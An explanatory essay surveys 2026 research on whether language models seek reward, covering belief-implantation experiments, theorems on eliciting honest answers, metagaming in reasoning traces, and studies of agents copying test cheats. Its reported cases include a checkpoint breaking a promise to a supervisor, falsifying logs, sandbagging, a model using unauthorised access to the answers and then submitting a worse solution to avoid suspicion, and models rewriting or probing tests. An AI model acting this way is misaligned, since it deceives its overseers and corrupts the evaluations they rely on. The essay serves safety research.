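A model can behave well because it has learned what people want, or because it predicts what its grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what people want.

Simpler systems also do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. In both cases, developers can add training examples where the intended rule and the learned one give different results, such as levels with the coin on the left. This may not work on a model that predicts its grader, because the grader also scores the added examples, and a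 model that predicts those scores well still gets full marks.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. Models can be reward-seeking to different degrees. The grader might be a reward model, a set of automatic tests, or a monitor that watches the model after release. A model can earn high scores without being a reward-seeker. The agent that learned by trial and error to suppress CUDA errors needs no concept of a grader, and neither does a model that has picked up one trick, such as skipping difficult tests. A reward-seeker would stop skipping tests if it came to believe that the grader penalised doing so.

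### A theorem about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can guarantee that a model reports its own beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021, asking how to train a capable AI to answer honestly even about things its developers can't observe. In one example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Developers can check its answers about temperature, but if no instrument recorded sunshine, they can only judge its answers about sunshine against their own best guess.

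The theorems depend on three definitions:

- An answer is **truthful** if it is correct.
- An answer is **honest** if the AI's own beliefs make it the most probable one. If the AI observes o and the question is about Y, the answer y is honest when P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′, with P standing for the AI's own probabilities.
- An agent is **robustly capable** over a set of situations if it earns the highest possible average score in every one of them.

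A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when they mislead him. A robustly capable agent always scores as well as possible, which is an idealisation because no real system does. A robustly capable weather reporter, scored on the real weather, would stop trusting a wind gauge that had jammed at zero and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Robust capability refers only to the score, so if the score measures agreement with an evaluator, a robustly capable agent agrees with the evaluator as often as it can.

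Suppose an AI labels programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer gives it 1 point whenever its label matches their judgment. The engineer overlooks one type of bug 90% of the time, but the AI can recognise it. For a program with such a bug, the honest label "faulty" earns 0.1 points on average and "correct" earns 0.9. If the engineer instead made random mistakes on 10% of all programs, "faulty" would earn 0.9 on average, so the honest label would score higher.

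Friedl and colleagues call the engineer's blind spot a learnable mistake, because the AI's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The score depends only on matching the evaluator, so an agent scores best by giving the answer the evaluator would give. They call an agent that always does this an evaluation simulator. The proof shows only that the agent matches the evaluator in the situations that training covers, which is enough to make it dishonest there.

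Perfect feedback doesn't restore the guarantee. The second theorem assumes an evaluator who never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, such as on a program with an unusually subtle bug. The argument has four steps:

1. During training, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer always amount to the same thing.
2. An agent that follows either rule therefore earns the highest possible score.
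3. A training procedure that is indifferent between robustly capable agents has no reason to prefer one rule to the other.
4. On the program with the subtle bug, the two agents give different answers, and only one of them is honest.

The procedure may therefore produce the simulator. This problem differs from the ambiguity in an evaluator's feedback described earlier, because here every judgment in the training data is correct.

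The theorem shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Developers therefore can't be certain of getting an honest agent, but the same assumptions allow one, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one. Real neural networks learn some rules more easily than others, and honesty might be the easier rule because simulating an evaluator requires a model of that person's mistakes as well as of the world. But a language model has already learned a great deal about human mistakes from its training text.

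The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, which would let developers reward honesty directly. Their proofs assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, published a way to measure which rule a real model has learned. They change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

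Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead implant the belief by training:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one thing. It writes as many again about another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite.
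2. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents. Another copy trains on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare what they do.

The documents describe what each authority wants but not how an AI behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The experiment includes an opposing authority because models generalise from one preference to another. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too.

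For most tasks, the researchers measure the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( q / (1 − q) )

Here p is how often the model does something when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and q is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other authority's.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified which authority a version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new aim least well. The method is therefore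 more reliable for tracking changes in a model than for ranking which authorities it favours.

The main experiments used checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These came from reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities and had received no safety training. The researchers first implanted beliefs about harmless style choices, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader over users, the leadership and an invented European law more strongly than earlier ones did. The gaps among those other three authorities changed little between checkpoints. This is good evidence that the change was specific to the grader, because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have shown larger gaps for every pair.

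The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to complete a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

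| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint followed the grader in both directions. It mostly kept its promise even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done at any cost.

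Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so believing that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it much more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, removed most of the dishonesty. A developer who saw only the honest copy might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader's tests would fail unless it used the tool. It decided to make a false promise, which it called "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The researchers chose this transcript because it was so clear. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

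Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks with rewards for passing tests, and both learned to rewrite the tests. With this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The implanted documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so learning this kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

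The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the public never used these checkpoints. The honesty experiment did not test a pair of authorities without the grader, which was the control that made the style experiment convincing. Some of the growth from 16 to 78 points could therefore come from the late checkpoint's better recall of the documents. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

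A small gap would be hard to interpret in a new model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the implanted beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so a small gap could mean that the new model had not absorbed the beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide its real preferences.

### What models write about their graders

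Many reasoning models write out their thoughts before acting, and these texts give a more direct but less reliable view. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the same o3 training run for OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's story. For example, a model that is supposed to be filing a company report reasons about how someone will score it.

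During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general also became more common on ordinary engineering tasks. It increased even on a task where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

The reasoning also depended on incentives. In one version of a test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. As training went on, the model mentioned being evaluated more often in this version, but not in another where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

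Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI deployed after further training, including safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → deployed o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |

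The model almost stopped falsifying logs, a large improvement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether it had learned to be honest for the intended reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. The other two rows show that safety training doesn't reliably remove metagaming. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, OpenAI reports that reasoning about the reward process also increased when models that had already had safety training were given more capabilities training, though it had not studied this in depth.

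In ordinary use, such reasoning was rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

Højmark and colleagues collected evidence about newer models from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a model, and from an outside evaluation:

- Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
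- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, according to the independent evaluator METR.

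The Fable 5 result is the most informative of these, because the researchers intervened on the representation and saw the behaviour change. Written reasoning about a grader is weaker evidence, because a model may think about its grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. In one of the o3 tests, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

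### Copying a cheat that the reviewer rejected

If models act on what they infer about the grader, showing them what it accepts and rejects should change their behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to cheat, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. Many agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

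Approval strongly affected whether agents cheated. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without any example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

Rejection had a weaker effect than this account predicts. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents shown this record cheated. If they had learned from it only what earns approval, they should have cheated about as rarely as agents that saw honest work. In a separate test, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, but this reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

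One explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat, as well as suggesting that cheating is allowed. Language models readily reuse solutions they have just seen, and the cheat was the only code that passed. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Adding that a teammate had submitted the cheat and had it accepted made no further difference in that experiment.

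The results rule out the simplest account, in which agents read the label and do whatever it marks as approved, but they don't rule out reward-seeking. Agents could run the visible tests themselves and see the cheat pass. An agent used to earning rewards for passing tests might trust that experience more than a label in a file.

Some agents also responded to more than the score. When a note said that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1 copied accepted cheats less often, with its rate falling from 86% to 44%, although passing the test would still have earned acceptance. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used, fell only from 95% to 81%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models' weights didn't change during the experiments, so these differences reflect what each model had learned earlier.

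### Does reward become the aim?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to expect reinforcement learning to produce models that aim at reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it generally should not be expected to. In Turner's account, reward is a signal that changes the network. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. This process does not require the robot to think about reward or want it.

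Turner argued, against a common objection, that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. This resembles the second theorem by Friedl and colleagues, in which the data favour neither the honest agent nor the simulator.

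Others think Turner's conclusion is too broad. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for many kinds of learning algorithms. Even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does its own planning, and that planning could aim at reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022, he thought that an agent early in training would have no concept of reward, and so no thoughts about it for training to reinforce. But a language model has already learned about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward from its pretraining text. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts that training could reinforce such thoughts, and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did before.

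He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. He argues that writing the expected test answers into a program is finding an unintended solution, which is different from caring about the number the grader outputs. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also doubted that anyone could reliably test a model's motives. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that it wants to do well, may be imitating what it has read about AI, or may want the reward for some further purpose.

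The experiments with implanted beliefs answer part of this doubt because they measure how a model acts when its beliefs about the grader change, regardless of what it writes. They are strong evidence against the idea that reward shapes a model's habits without the model ever tracking what earns reward. But they don't refute Turner's prediction. To count against it, a model would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time in varied situations, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise did so to finish the task. In another transcript, which comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw data showing that the grader rewarded even ones and disregarded the request. This is a single selected example, and the model didn't tamper with the reward.

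Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards while they are under oversight. They could behave differently once the grader no longer has power over them, since a model that wanted approval only as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it.
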